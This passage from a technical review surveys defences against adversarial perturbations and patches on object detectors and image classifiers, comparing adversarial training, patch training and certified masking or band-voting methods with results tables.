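The drop in clean score nearly disappears on data with fewer classes. On the KITTI driving scenes, which have three classes, LipSSD's clean score was only 3 points below SSD's. A hiding attack of size 1 lowered LipSSD's score by less than a point and SSD's by 47 points. Small objects are still a problem for LipSSD, and on images of distant runways an attack of the same size cut its score from 94.8% to 47.7%.

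The next table combines both approaches on Pascal VOC. Lébé and colleagues trained with a budget of 1 and tested with a budget of 5. The adversarial training used the class and box attacks, but not the other three.

| Detector | Clean AP@50 | Class attack | Box attack | Hiding | Fabrication | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 78.7 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| SSD, adversarially trained | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 33.1 | 32.6 | 38.4 |
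| SLipSSD | 65.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 7.3 | 8.3 | 13.6 |
| SLipSSD, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 34.7 | 36.2 | 53.7 |

Adversarial training held up reasonably well against new attacks at five times the training budget. Under the hiding attack, the adversarially trained SSD kept about half of its clean score, whereas the ordinary SSD found almost nothing. Adding the Lipschitz limit improved the result on every unfamiliar attack, by 15 points for mislabelling but only 1.6 points for hiding, which matters most where people wear patches. A budget of 5 is still small, since a loud patch covering 1% of a 300 by 300 image has an ℓ2 size of 26.

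### Mixing attacks in training

Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, tested far larger perturbations. They fine-tuned two older detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, on images altered by four published attacks. EBAD and CAA mainly change class labels, OSFD disrupts both labels and boxes, and PhantomSponges adds false boxes. EBAD, CAA and OSFD take 17 to 84 seconds per image, which is too long to repeat at every weight update. Winter and colleagues therefore trained on images altered in advance, a simpler procedure than the min-max objective.

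The table gives YOLOv3's AP@50, averaged over the classes of Pascal VOC. The CAA column refers to its stronger setting.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Clean | EBAD, 50/255 | OSFD | CAA | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 63.9 |
| EBAD, 10/255 | 75.4 | 39.3 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 66.2 |
| EBAD, 50/255 | 68.7 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 66.8 | 64.7 |
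| OSFD | 73.5 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD at 50/255 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 69.6 | 67.4 |

Training on the mixture worked nearly as well against each of its two attacks as training on that attack alone. It worked better than training on either one alone against CAA and PhantomSponges, which were not in the training set. Winter and colleagues conclude that developers should combine strong attacks with different aims. The mixture also worked for Faster R-CNN, though AP@50 on clean images was 74.3%, compared with 80.4% after clean fine-tuning. Replacing some of the altered images with clean ones reduced robustness more than it improved clean accuracy. When only a quarter of the training images carried CAA perturbations, YOLOv3 gained 2 points on clean images, but its score against OSFD fell from 53.0% to 23.0%.

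Robustness did not extend well to larger budgets. The detector trained on EBAD at 10/255 scored 70.1% against that attack at the same budget, 51.8% at 30/255 and 39.3% at 50/255. Training on large perturbations also did not ensure robustness to smaller ones from a different attack. The detector trained on EBAD at 50/255 scored only 49.4% against OSFD, even though OSFD makes smaller changes in both norms. The average ℓ2 size is about 80 for EBAD and 32 for OSFD, and the largest change is 50/255 for EBAD and 7/255 for OSFD. The training budget alone is therefore not enough to predict how a detector will do against a different attack within that budget.

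These scores probably overstate the protection. The detector trained on OSFD scored 73.9% under CAA's weaker setting, slightly above its 73.5% on clean images. An attack recalculated against the trained detector should not raise its score, so the test images were probably made for the original detector. Fine-tuning on clean images alone raised the score against EBAD at 10/255 from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues attribute this to a closer match between training and test photographs, but attacks made for the original detector would also raise the score.

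The benchmark also contains no attack designed mainly to hide objects, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with published code. They deliberately left out patches because the burden a patch places on the attacker depends on its area, shape and conspicuousness, which the usual norms do not measure.

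## Tests on physical attacks, and training on patches instead

In 2019, Wu and colleagues tested adversarial training and randomised smoothing against patch-like attacks on image classifiers, and believed they were the first to do so. They didn't test detectors, and they added the eyeglasses and stickers to image files instead of printing them. They consider these simulated attacks harder to defend against than physical ones.

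### Eyeglass frames and stop signs

The face classifier distinguished ten people in images of 224 by 224 pixels. Without an attack, it classified 98.94% of the test images correctly. The attacker had complete knowledge of the model and could choose the colours inside eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the image.

Wu and colleagues adversarially trained versions of this classifier at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. They also tried curriculum training, which starts at 4/255 and repeatedly doubles the budget during training, up to 32/255. Training directly at 8/255 produced the most robust version, but its accuracy was still below 40% under strong frame attacks and had fallen below 70% on unaltered images. Curriculum training preserved much more accuracy on unaltered images but protected far less against the frames.

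Randomised smoothing did worse. Wu and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per image and tried noise levels of σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Even fairly weak frame attacks cut accuracy to below 20%, and strong ones often cut it to close to zero.

The order was reversed on stop signs, where smoothing did better than adversarial training. The classifier had to recognise 16 kinds of road sign in 32 by 32 pixel images, and the attacker placed simulated stickers on 40 stop signs. Under the strongest attack, the undefended classifier recognised 25% of the signs. The best adversarially trained version, from curriculum training up to 16/255, recognised 42.5%, and smoothing with σ = 0.25 recognised 62.5%, or eight more signs. Smoothing gave inconsistent results on this task, so its figure is an average over five runs.

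The certified radius is too small to account for smoothing's better results here. With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 copies, it is at most about 0.62, which does not cover even one pixel turning from black to white. Any protection smoothing gave against the stickers was empirical, and it did not appear in the tests on faces.

### Wrong threat model, or too hard a training problem

Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for these results. Training a network to resist norm-bounded perturbations may be too hard, or such perturbations may be the wrong model of a physical attack. They favour the second explanation, because the same kinds of model did much better against the perturbations they were built to resist. The table shows this for curriculum training on faces. Each column gives the percentage of images classified correctly under whole-image attacks of the stated size.

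| Final training budget | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 98.94 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 |
| 4/255 | 97.45 | 85.74 | 46.60 | 5.11 |
| 8/255 | 96.17 | 88.94 | 69.36 | 9.57 |
| 16/255 | 90.64 | 83.83 | 73.62 | 35.96 |
| 32/255 | 80.85 | 74.04 | 63.82 | 43.62 |

Training on the wrong threat model is a good explanation for the failures against the frames at small perturbation budgets. Models trained at 4/255 and 8/255 kept 86% and 69% accuracy under attacks of the same size, so the training had worked, but the robustness did not carry over to the frames. The explanation is much weaker at 16/255, because that model got only 36% right under the attack it was trained on.

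Other runs failed altogether. Direct training at 16/255 made no progress on faces. Curriculum training up to 32/255 produced a road-sign classifier that misclassified more than 90% of unaltered stop signs. So the training problem becomes too hard at budgets still far below the change a sticker can make to a pixel. Both explanations seem right, but over different ranges of budgets.

If the frames change colour values by a root-mean-square of 0.5, their total (ℓ2) size on these images is about 49, the same as changing every value in the image by 32/255. The model from the last stage of curriculum training was therefore trained on perturbations as large in total as the frames, yet it resisted the frames less well than the model trained directly at 8/255. This suggests that how concentrated the change is matters, as well as its total size, although this model did so poorly at 16/255 that it can't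 have learned much from 32/255.

The evidence does not show whether smoothing failed against the frames because of their shape or their size. With σ = 1, the smoothed face classifier was 83% accurate under ℓ2 attacks of size 3, which reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 3%. But the frames are about 16 times that size, and smoothing might have failed against a perturbation that large of any shape.

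### Training on rectangles

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose keeps the min-max objective and changes what the imagined attacker may do. The attacker places one rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the image and chooses the colours inside it. For each training image, the algorithm approximates the worst such rectangle:

1. Try a plain grey rectangle at many positions and record the loss at each.
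2. Fix the rectangle where the loss is highest.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle only. In the face experiments each value may move by half the full range, which is enough to reach any colour from mid-grey.

Moving the rectangle five pixels at a time across a face image takes almost 2,000 forward passes before PGD begins. A faster version uses gradients to find the 30 positions where changing the pixels would affect the loss most, and tries only those.

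The training rectangles covered about 5% of each road-sign image. Under the strongest sticker attack, the resulting classifier recognised 90.5% of the stop signs with the full search and 84% with the faster one. Its training had not included these stickers, which are small rectangles in fixed places. Across all 16 kinds of sign, clean accuracy dropped from 98.69% to 92.51% with the full search and to 95.82% with the faster one.

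The rectangles covered about 10% of each face image. Training on them protected far better against the eyeglass frames than either standard method, even though the frames look nothing like solid rectangles. Wu and colleagues then tried randomly placed square patches of increasing size. The table gives the percentage of faces classified correctly.

| Face classifier | No patch | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
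|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.30 | 80.69 | 41.21 | 19.41 | 9.76 | 5.75 |
| Curriculum training up to 16/255 | 94.15 | 48.26 | 34.38 | 28.85 | 23.54 | 19.02 |
| Smoothing, σ = 1 | 98.83 | 61.99 | 36.26 | 33.80 | 24.68 | 16.02 |
| Training on 100 × 50 rectangles | 99.30 | 98.72 | 97.83 | 97.18 | 81.24 | 24.19 |
| Training on 70 × 70 rectangles | 99.41 | 98.37 | 97.29 | 96.53 | 63.23 | 44.14 |

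Rectangle training worked well against patches up to 1.5 times as large as those in training, and it did not reduce accuracy on clean images. It failed when the patch covered a quarter of the image. Occlusion may explain some of that failure, since a square that size can hide much of a face. The attack was also fairly weak because it used one pattern for all faces and aimed at one wrong answer. A pattern made for each image might have been more effective at every size.

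Every version of the face classifier given norm-bounded adversarial training did worse than the undefended classifier against the 5% patch. The same kind of training helped on road signs, raising accuracy against a 5% patch from 75.87% to 86.93%. Whether robustness to faint perturbations carries over to patches evidently depends on the task, so a defender can't count on it without testing.

### The cost of moving patch training to detectors

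Other early work on patch training also dealt with classifiers. In 2020, Rao, Stutz and Schiele moved the training patch to a more damaging position at each attack step. Vax-a-Net, from the same year, used a second network to generate patches while the classifier learned to resist them. In 2021, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher chose one of several candidate patches and refined it.

Li and colleagues calculated how much computation these methods would need on a detector, where one image can contain many objects and each may carry a patch. For *n* objects, *t* candidate positions and *k* PGD steps, rectangle training would need *n* × (*t* + *k*) passes through the network for every weight update. With ten people, 30 positions and 30 steps, that is 600 passes. The method of Rao and colleagues repeats the search for a position at every step, so it would need *n* × *k* × (1 + *t*) passes, or 9,300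 with the same numbers.

These counts assume that the algorithm handles one object at a time. But a single backward pass gives the gradient for every pixel in the image, so PGD could refine all ten patches together, and a careful adaptation would probably need far fewer than 600 passes. It would still need many more than ordinary training, which uses one.

### PBCAT

Patch-based composite adversarial training (PBCAT) combines small patches on objects with a faint perturbation over the whole image. Li and colleagues designed it for object detectors and used COCO images for training. The threat model allows a patch inside the bounding box of every object. During training, each object has a 50% chance of carrying a patch, so the detector also trains on objects without patches.

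The method places a square patch at a random position near the centre of the box. If the position were fixed, the detector could learn to infer the box's edges from the patch. The method then divides the square into 64 smaller squares and calculates how strongly the loss responds to changes in the pixels of each one. It keeps the 32 squares with the strongest response and leaves the others unpatched. On a person whose box measures 40 by 100 pixels, the whole square is about 30 pixels wide, and the half that remains covers about 12% of the box.

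Each colour value in the patch can change by at most 64/255, about a quarter of the full range, whereas a printed patch has no such limit. In the rest of the image, the limit is 4/255.

To save computation, PBCAT uses free adversarial training, which computes the gradients for the image and the weights in the same backward pass. It updates the perturbation and the weights together, eight times on each batch of images, and makes correspondingly fewer passes over the dataset.

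Li and colleagues tested PBCAT on three detectors of different design: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector FCOS and the transformer-based DN-DETR. They compared it with ordinary training and with norm-bounded ℓ∞ training at 4/255. The patch in the table is the one Thys and colleagues introduced, recalculated for each defended detector. AdvTexture is a repeating pattern that covers a person's clothes, and AdvCaT is a clothing pattern designed to pass for camouflage. All the attacks are digital and adaptive, and the figures are AP@50 for people.

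| Detector | Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | ℓ∞ | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| FCOS | ℓ∞ | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| FCOS | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| DN-DETR | ℓ∞ | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
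| DN-DETR | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

PBCAT did best in every comparison, though its gain over ordinary training against the patch was only 4 points on FCOS, compared with 40 on Faster R-CNN.

The ℓ∞ training included no patches, and the detectors' results are as uneven as those of the face and road-sign classifiers. Faster R-CNN gained 19 points against the patch, while FCOS lost 24. DN-DETR gained 21 points against the patch but none against clothing. Results also differ between versions of ℓ∞ training. Faster R-CNN trained with Zhang and Wang's 2019 method scored 34.5% against AdvCaT but only 1.4% against AdvTexture.

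Even so, ℓ∞ training on Faster R-CNN compares well with defences designed for patches. Li and colleagues tested ten of these. Most look for the patch and erase it or suppress its effect inside the network. Jedi came closest to PBCAT against the patch, with 64.4%. None of the ten scored above 6% against either clothing pattern.

PBCAT lowered Faster R-CNN's clean accuracy only slightly on ordinary photographs of people, where AP@50 was 96.2% after ordinary training and 95.4% after PBCAT. On the computer-generated scenes that Li and colleagues used for the clothing tests, the detector scored 86.4% on unaltered clothes after ordinary training and 92.5% after PBCAT.

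Training Faster R-CNN on patches took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours for ℓ∞ training. For DN-DETR, the times were 48 and 32 hours. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to selecting the patch squares, which ran on an ordinary processor and could be made faster. These times exclude the computationally intensive adversarial training on ImageNet that the detector's feature extractor must already have undergone. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO detectors, which many installed systems use, because nobody had published a feature extractor trained this way for them.

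### How much of the gain comes from patches

To find out which parts of PBCAT matter, Li and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN with some of them removed.

| Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint perturbation | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Both, with squares chosen by gradient | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

Training on square patches alone did not help. The detector scored 35.4% against the patch, slightly below the undefended detector's 37.3%. Adding imperceptible ℓ∞ perturbations to the patch training more than doubled the patch-only score. Training on ℓ∞ perturbations without patches had reached 56.1%, so the two kinds of perturbation clearly work better together, but on this evidence the ℓ∞ perturbations are indispensable.

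This differs from the rectangle experiments, in which training on patches alone worked very well. One possible reason is that rectangle training searched for the most damaging position and let the colours vary freely, while PBCAT placed its square patches at random and let them change each pixel value by at most a quarter of the range. Another is that classifying ten faces is much easier than finding every object in a street. No experiment has yet tested these explanations separately.

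The choice of squares matters most against clothing. The full method, which picks half of the squares by gradient, scored 63.3% against AdvTexture (reported elsewhere as 60.2%). The score fell to 14.2% when half were picked at random, to 19.0% when 70% were kept, and to 20.4% when single pixels were chosen instead of squares. Against AdvCaT, however, single pixels gave the best result, at 59.4%.

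This sensitivity is a reason to be cautious about the claim that PBCAT withstands unseen attacks. The detector did not train on clothing patterns, but Li and colleagues compared the settings using the same two patterns behind the headline results. Someone choosing the settings without knowing the attack might easily have got a much weaker detector. Two patch attacks not used in these comparisons provide better evidence. They lowered the undefended Faster R-CNN's AP@50 to 31.7% and 54.4%, while the PBCAT version scored 90.9% and 86.3%. However, the attacks were not adaptive, since the patches were made for the undefended detector.

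The tests on real clothes have the same limitation. Li and colleagues ran PBCAT on four videos of people in adversarial clothes, filmed indoors and outdoors, and report that it found the wearer in most frames. The videos came from the researchers who had developed the clothing attacks, so the patterns predate PBCAT and were not made to defeat it. The ℓ∞-trained detector that Zhang and colleagues tested also did very well against clothes made for another model, but it missed the wearer in most frames when the clothes were made for it.

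### Covering many patches

A detector trained on only a few patches may learn to recognise only those patches. Producing a wide variety is slow, because each patch takes hours to compute. Lee, Na and colleagues (2025), in *IPG*, needed 49.4 hours on one graphics card to make a single patch against YOLOv5 in the usual way, from more than 23,000 photographs. Their alternative, Incremental Patch Generation, uses a new random sample of about 550 photographs for each patch and starts from the previous patch instead of from noise. It produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, or about four and a half hours each.

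The patches that took less computation to make were nearly as effective. YOLOv5 missed 60.0% of objects with them and 66.9% with the patch that took more. Both figures exaggerate the effect of the patterns, because the detector already missed about 40% of the objects in unaltered images. In a later test, it missed 52.5% with patches of random noise and 62.1% with optimised ones, so the optimised pattern accounted for about ten percentage points.

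Lee and colleagues then trained YOLOv5 on a mixture of clean images and images carrying 50 of these patches. Clean AP@50 hardly changed, falling from 65.8% to 65.5%. On images with the patches used in training, the share of objects the detector missed fell by 46 points to 16.2%. But when Lee and colleagues made new patches against the trained detector, it missed 58.8% of objects, only 3 points less than before training.

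The result on familiar patches is also odd. The trained detector's precision, averaged over stricter overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 75.5% on patched images and 46.8% on clean ones. Covering part of an object with a patch should not make the object easier to find. The detector may have learned that a patch indicates an object, or the test may have reused training images. Either way, the 16.2% is not a reliable measure of robustness.

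Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) warn of this shortcut in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. If too many objects in the training images carry patches, they write, the detector comes to treat the patch as part of the object and reports objects that are not there. They therefore put patches on only a quarter of the people during training. In testing, they also scattered patches away from people, which penalises a detector that has learned to look for patches.

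They made a patch against YOLOv10, trained the detector on it, then made a new patch against the trained detector, continuing through five rounds of training. Average precision for people, again averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 0.59 on clean images. Plain grey squares lowered it to 0.52 by covering part of the body. The trained detectors stayed within 0.01 of the original on clean images.

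In the simplest version, each detector trained on only the newest patch. Averaged over all pairings of patches and detectors, precision was 0.10 lower than with grey squares, and in the worst pairing it was 0.16 lower. Using three new patches per round helped, but each new detector partly lost its resistance to the previous round's patches. Keeping all earlier patches in the training set prevented this loss. Later detectors then did better on average than earlier ones, but newly made patches still lowered their precision more than grey squares did. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough to harden a detector efficiently against such patches.

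It is unknown whether more rounds would close the gap. Each patch took about 3.5 hours to make, which limited the experiment, and Bayer and colleagues could not tell whether the contest between patches and detector would stabilise. When the training set kept all earlier patches, patches from later rounds tended to do more damage to 21 undefended YOLO detectors than the first ones did. A defender's training patches could therefore help an attacker.

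### Where patch training stops

Training on larger patches to counter larger attacks helped only up to a point. With 16 squares per patch instead of 64, Li and colleagues made the training patch 50% wider, and the score against the patch attack rose from 78.3% to 80.4%. Doubling the width lowered that score to 63.4% and the score against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%. Their standard setting still limits how much each colour can change, so removing that limit could make training even harder.

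Clothing is the clearest example of an attack that goes beyond what a detector was trained to resist. Zhang and colleagues' pattern does not have to repeat like AdvTexture or pass for camouflage like AdvCaT, so the attacker has more choice. In simulation, it reduced an ℓ∞-trained Faster R-CNN to an AP@50 of 5.97%. That detector came from the same earlier project as the one that scored 30.5% and 39.6% in Li and colleagues' tests. PBCAT was not tested against this pattern. Its scores of 60.2% and 56.4% may well fall a long way against it, since AdvTexture and AdvCaT give the attacker less freedom.

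The clothes that Zhang and colleagues made for the adversarially trained detector were less effective against the undefended one, hiding the wearer in 68% of frames, compared with 96% for clothes made for the undefended detector. An attacker who doesn't know which detector is in use therefore has to compromise, although a pattern made for several detectors at once lost surprisingly little effectiveness.

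Patch position is another gap. PBCAT places its training patches inside objects' bounding boxes, as do Bayer and colleagues. A poster on a wall beside a pedestrian lies outside those boxes, where PBCAT trains only on changes of up to 4/255. Rectangle training allows patches in any position, but Wu and colleagues tested it only on classifiers. The detector tests also concentrate on hiding attacks, so fabrication attacks are less tested.

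Distance can weaken the defence as well as the attack. As the person moved away from the camera, Zhang and colleagues' adversarial clothes became less effective against most of the defences, but not against the adversarially trained detector. They suspect that this detector is simply worse at finding small objects. A detector trained on patches could have the same weakness if it starts from the same kind of pre-training.

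More training examples would narrow some of these gaps but cannot guarantee robustness. A patch of 42 by 42 pixels has 5,292 colour values, each with 256 possible levels, and it can appear at many positions, angles and sizes. PGD tries only a tiny share of these combinations, so a new search may still find a damaging pattern. Lee and colleagues found such patterns when they made new patches for a detector that had just learned to resist 50 old ones.

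## Certificates that count patch area instead of perturbation size

A detector trained on patches may still be vulnerable to a new pattern that a later search finds. A certificate can cover every pattern if it limits where the attacker may change the image but not which colours they use. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this threat model for classifiers. The attacker places one square patch of a given width anywhere in the image and sets the pixels inside it to any value. The guarantee therefore depends on how much of the image the patch can touch, whatever the pattern's contrast.

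One such method, like randomised smoothing, takes a vote over predictions on altered copies of the image, but it hides most of each copy instead of adding Gaussian noise to all of it. If the hidden part contains the whole patch, the copy is identical to one made from the unpatched image, so the attacker can't change the prediction for that copy.

The shape of the visible part greatly affects the certificate. Suppose an image of 8 by 8 pixels contains a patch of 3 by 3, and each copy shows only four pixels. Four pixels picked at random include at least one patch pixel 46% of the time. A randomly placed block of 2 by 2 pixels touches the patch only 25% of the time, and four neighbouring pixels also give a network more information than four scattered ones. Levine and Feizi tried blocks, horizontal bands and vertical bands, and got the best certificates with vertical bands.

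### Counting votes over vertical bands

The method extracts a band *s* pixels wide starting at each column of the image. A band that runs past the right edge continues at the left edge, so an image *w* pixels wide gives *w* bands. A network trained on such bands classifies each one, and the method outputs the class with the most votes.

A patch *m* pixels wide touches a band if the band starts on one of the patch's own columns or on one of the *s* − 1 columns to its left. That makes *m* + *s* − 1 bands. In the worst case, each of them takes a vote from the winning class and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The result therefore cannot change if

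lead > 2(*m* + *s* − 1)

For an image 224 pixels wide, bands of 19 pixels and a patch of 32 pixels, the patch touches 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 bands, so the winning class must lead by more than 100 of the 224 votes. Suppose 140 bands give "car", 30 give "bus" and the rest are spread over other classes, so "car" leads by 110. If the attacker turns 50 "car" votes into "bus" votes, "car" still wins by 90 to 80. The defender can choose the patch width in the formula after the vote, and this vote certifies every patch up to 36 pixels wide.

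A high-contrast patch 32 pixels wide has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, far larger than the radii certified on ImageNet with Gaussian smoothing. Counting votes over bands covers this patch because the formula does not depend on the patch's contrast.

The formula also sets a maximum width. The lead cannot exceed 224 votes, so 2(*m* + 18) must be less than 224 and *m* must be less than 94. Even a unanimous vote certifies nothing against a patch 94 pixels wide or wider. (Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class with the lowest number, so under their rule a unanimous vote for that one class still passes at exactly 94.)

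The formula does not include the patch's height, so the vote that certifies an image against a 32-pixel square, which covers 2% of the image, also certifies it against a 32-pixel-wide strip from top to bottom, which covers 14%. A banner 94 pixels wide and 10 pixels high covers less than 2% of the image, but the method can't certify any image against it.

Because there are only 224 bands, the defender can run the network on all of them and count the votes exactly. This "derandomised" count makes the guarantee certain instead of highly probable. On CIFAR-10's small images, the count takes 32 passes, compared with 10,000 to 100,000 for the earlier method that kept random pixels. Using all the bands also raised certified accuracy by seven percentage points over a random sample of bands, because there was no sampling error to allow for.

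Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against patches of 5 by 5 pixels, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%. The best band width hardly depended on patch size, so one trained model can serve for several sizes. Results were much worse on ImageNet, where they certified 13.9% of images against patches of 42 by 42 pixels, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%.

The certificate does not cover faint perturbations of the whole image, which alter every band. When Levine and Feizi tested such an attack on CIFAR-10, their classifier was somewhat less accurate than an undefended one.

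### Networks that can read a narrow band

The certificate depends on how well the base network classifies a band that shows less than a tenth of the picture. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain et al., 2021) keeps the vote but replaces the convolutional base network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels first and spreads information across the image gradually, so it has to process the hidden area too. A vision transformer divides the image into small squares and passes information between all of them in each layer. It can therefore skip completely hidden squares, which also saves computation.

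The table gives their ImageNet results for patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The two ResNets are convolutional networks, and ViT-S and ViT-B are vision transformers, of which ViT-B is the larger. Accuracies are percentages of test images.

| Base network | Band width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds for 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5 | 18.3 | 149.5 |
| Wide ResNet-101-2 | 19 | 61.4 | 28.1 | 694.5 |
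| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 14.0 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2 | 38.2 | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth band | 19 | 68.3 | 36.9 | 3.2 |

ViT-B had more than twice the certified accuracy of ResNet-50 and took about a fifth of the time. Doubling the width of the bands raised clean accuracy by four points and barely lowered certified accuracy. With wider bands, the patch affects more votes, but the network classifies each band more reliably.

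Moving the band ten pixels at a time leaves about 23 bands instead of 224. The vote then takes only three to four times as long as one undefended pass through ViT-B, which takes 0.95 seconds for the same 1,024 images. But the undefended ViT-B classifies 81.8% of clean images correctly, and even the best version in the table is more than eight points less accurate on them.

### Masking the patch instead of showing a band

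PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang, Saeed Mahloujifar and Prateek Mittal published in 2022, avoids most of that loss by hiding a small part of the image and leaving the rest visible. The defender assumes a maximum patch size and prepares a set of masks so that at least one of them completely covers any such patch, wherever it is. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

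1. Classify the image without a mask, and then with each mask in turn.
2. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. Otherwise, take each masked image whose answer differs from the unmasked one and add every mask in turn as a second mask. If the answer never changes, return it.
4. If no masked image passes this check, return the answer for the unmasked image.

To certify a test image, the defender classifies the clean version under every pair of masks. If all pairs give the correct label, no patch of the assumed size can change the result. Suppose every pair gives "car", and the attacker adds a patch that turns the unmasked answer into "bus". One of the masks covers the patch completely. Under that mask the patched image is identical to the clean one, so the answer is "car" whichever second mask is added, and Step 3 finds "car". Another mask may leave part of the patch visible and give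 "truck". But adding the mask that covers the patch changes the answer back to "car", so "truck" fails the check.

The network always processes nearly complete images, which explains the high accuracy. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that PatchCleanser, using a vision transformer on ImageNet, reached 62.1% certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image. Its clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network.

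The drawback is that the number of passes can grow with the square of the number of masks. With 36 masks, a clean image takes 37 passes if all answers agree, but certifying a test image takes 666, one for each pair of masks (counting each mask paired with itself). PatchCURE (2024) is a more efficient version of masking. Zhou and colleagues measured its certified accuracy at 53.4% and its clean accuracy at 81.4% for a 32-pixel patch. Its results may differ from PatchCleanser's partly because the two used different underlying networks.

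CertMask is designed to need only one round of masking. It arranges the masks so that six of them each completely cover any patch of the assumed size, and classifies the image once under each mask. If the answers disagree and one class has exactly six votes, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority class. The number of passes grows in proportion to the number of masks, but the method needs many masks. For a 2% patch, Lyu and colleagues' formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masked images, more than five times the number of bands in the vote-counting method.

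Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% for this setting, 13 points above PatchCleanser, with a clean accuracy of 84.5%. They prove that the masks cover every patch often enough, but not that the voting rule then returns the correct label, and an attacker could probably defeat that rule. Only about six of the 1,176 masked images hide the whole patch. Suppose the correct label is "car" and the patch turns all but one of the other images into "bus", while that one still gives "car". "Car" then has seven votes instead of six, so the special rule doesn't apply and "bus" wins by majority.

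The coverage experiment adds to the doubt. When only one mask had to cover each patch, the correct label was guaranteed only one vote out of roughly 200, yet the reported certified accuracy rose to 78.6% for a 3% patch, the highest value in the comparison. Without a proof for the voting rule, these figures cannot yet be treated as certified robustness.

### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

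The certified accuracies above are for clean, labelled test images. A deployed system receives unlabelled images that may already contain a patch. A useful certificate for such an image would confirm that the system's output is the same as it would have been without a patch.

Zhou and colleagues prove that if PatchCleanser's test on pairs of masks certifies a clean image, it must reject every patched version that fools the unmasked network. This is because one mask covers the patch and restores the original answer, which differs from the unmasked network's answer. PatchCleanser may still return the correct label during such an attack, but it can't certify it.

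Counting votes over bands avoids this problem. If the winner leads by more than 100 votes on a patched image, removing the 32-pixel patch could not change the winner either. However, this method has lower clean accuracy.

MRCert extends masking to patched images by applying up to four masks at once. It starts with the test on pairs of masks. If the answers disagree, it searches for one mask under which the answer stays the same whichever two further masks are added. This suggests that the first mask has covered a single patch, and MRCert returns the answer given under that mask. It issues a certificate if the answer also stays the same under any three further masks. The extra masks are necessary because the proof has to cover the case where someone adds a second patch to the image.

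Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches, and the undefended network misclassified all of them. MRCert classified 49.0% correctly and certified 24.8%. PatchCURE classified 62.2% correctly but certified none. With 16-pixel patches, MRCert certified 35.1% of the images that the undefended network misclassified, and PatchCURE again certified none.

The next table compares the methods on clean ImageNet images for patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The last column gives the share of images for which the method certifies both the clean image and every version with one patch. VOT is a smoothing method from 2024.

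| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified with and without a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOT | 71.4 | 41.2 | 12.1 |
| PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | Impossible |
| MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 15.6 |

MRCert keeps the clean accuracy of masking and can also certify patched images, but its ordinary certified accuracy is 14 points lower than PatchCURE's. Certifying the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. The certificate assumes that the image contains at most one patch. It only confirms that a patch has not changed the answer, so MRCert can certify a wrong answer if the network misclassifies the clean image.

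### Finding an object in half an image

A detector doesn't produce a single answer to vote on, and hiding part of the image changes which boxes it returns. DetectorGuard (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) avoids this problem by running an ordinary detector alongside an image classifier that is certifiably robust to patches. If the classifier finds signs of an object that the detector's boxes don't account for, the system raises an alert and returns no detections. The robust classifier still makes many mistakes, which limits the guarantee.

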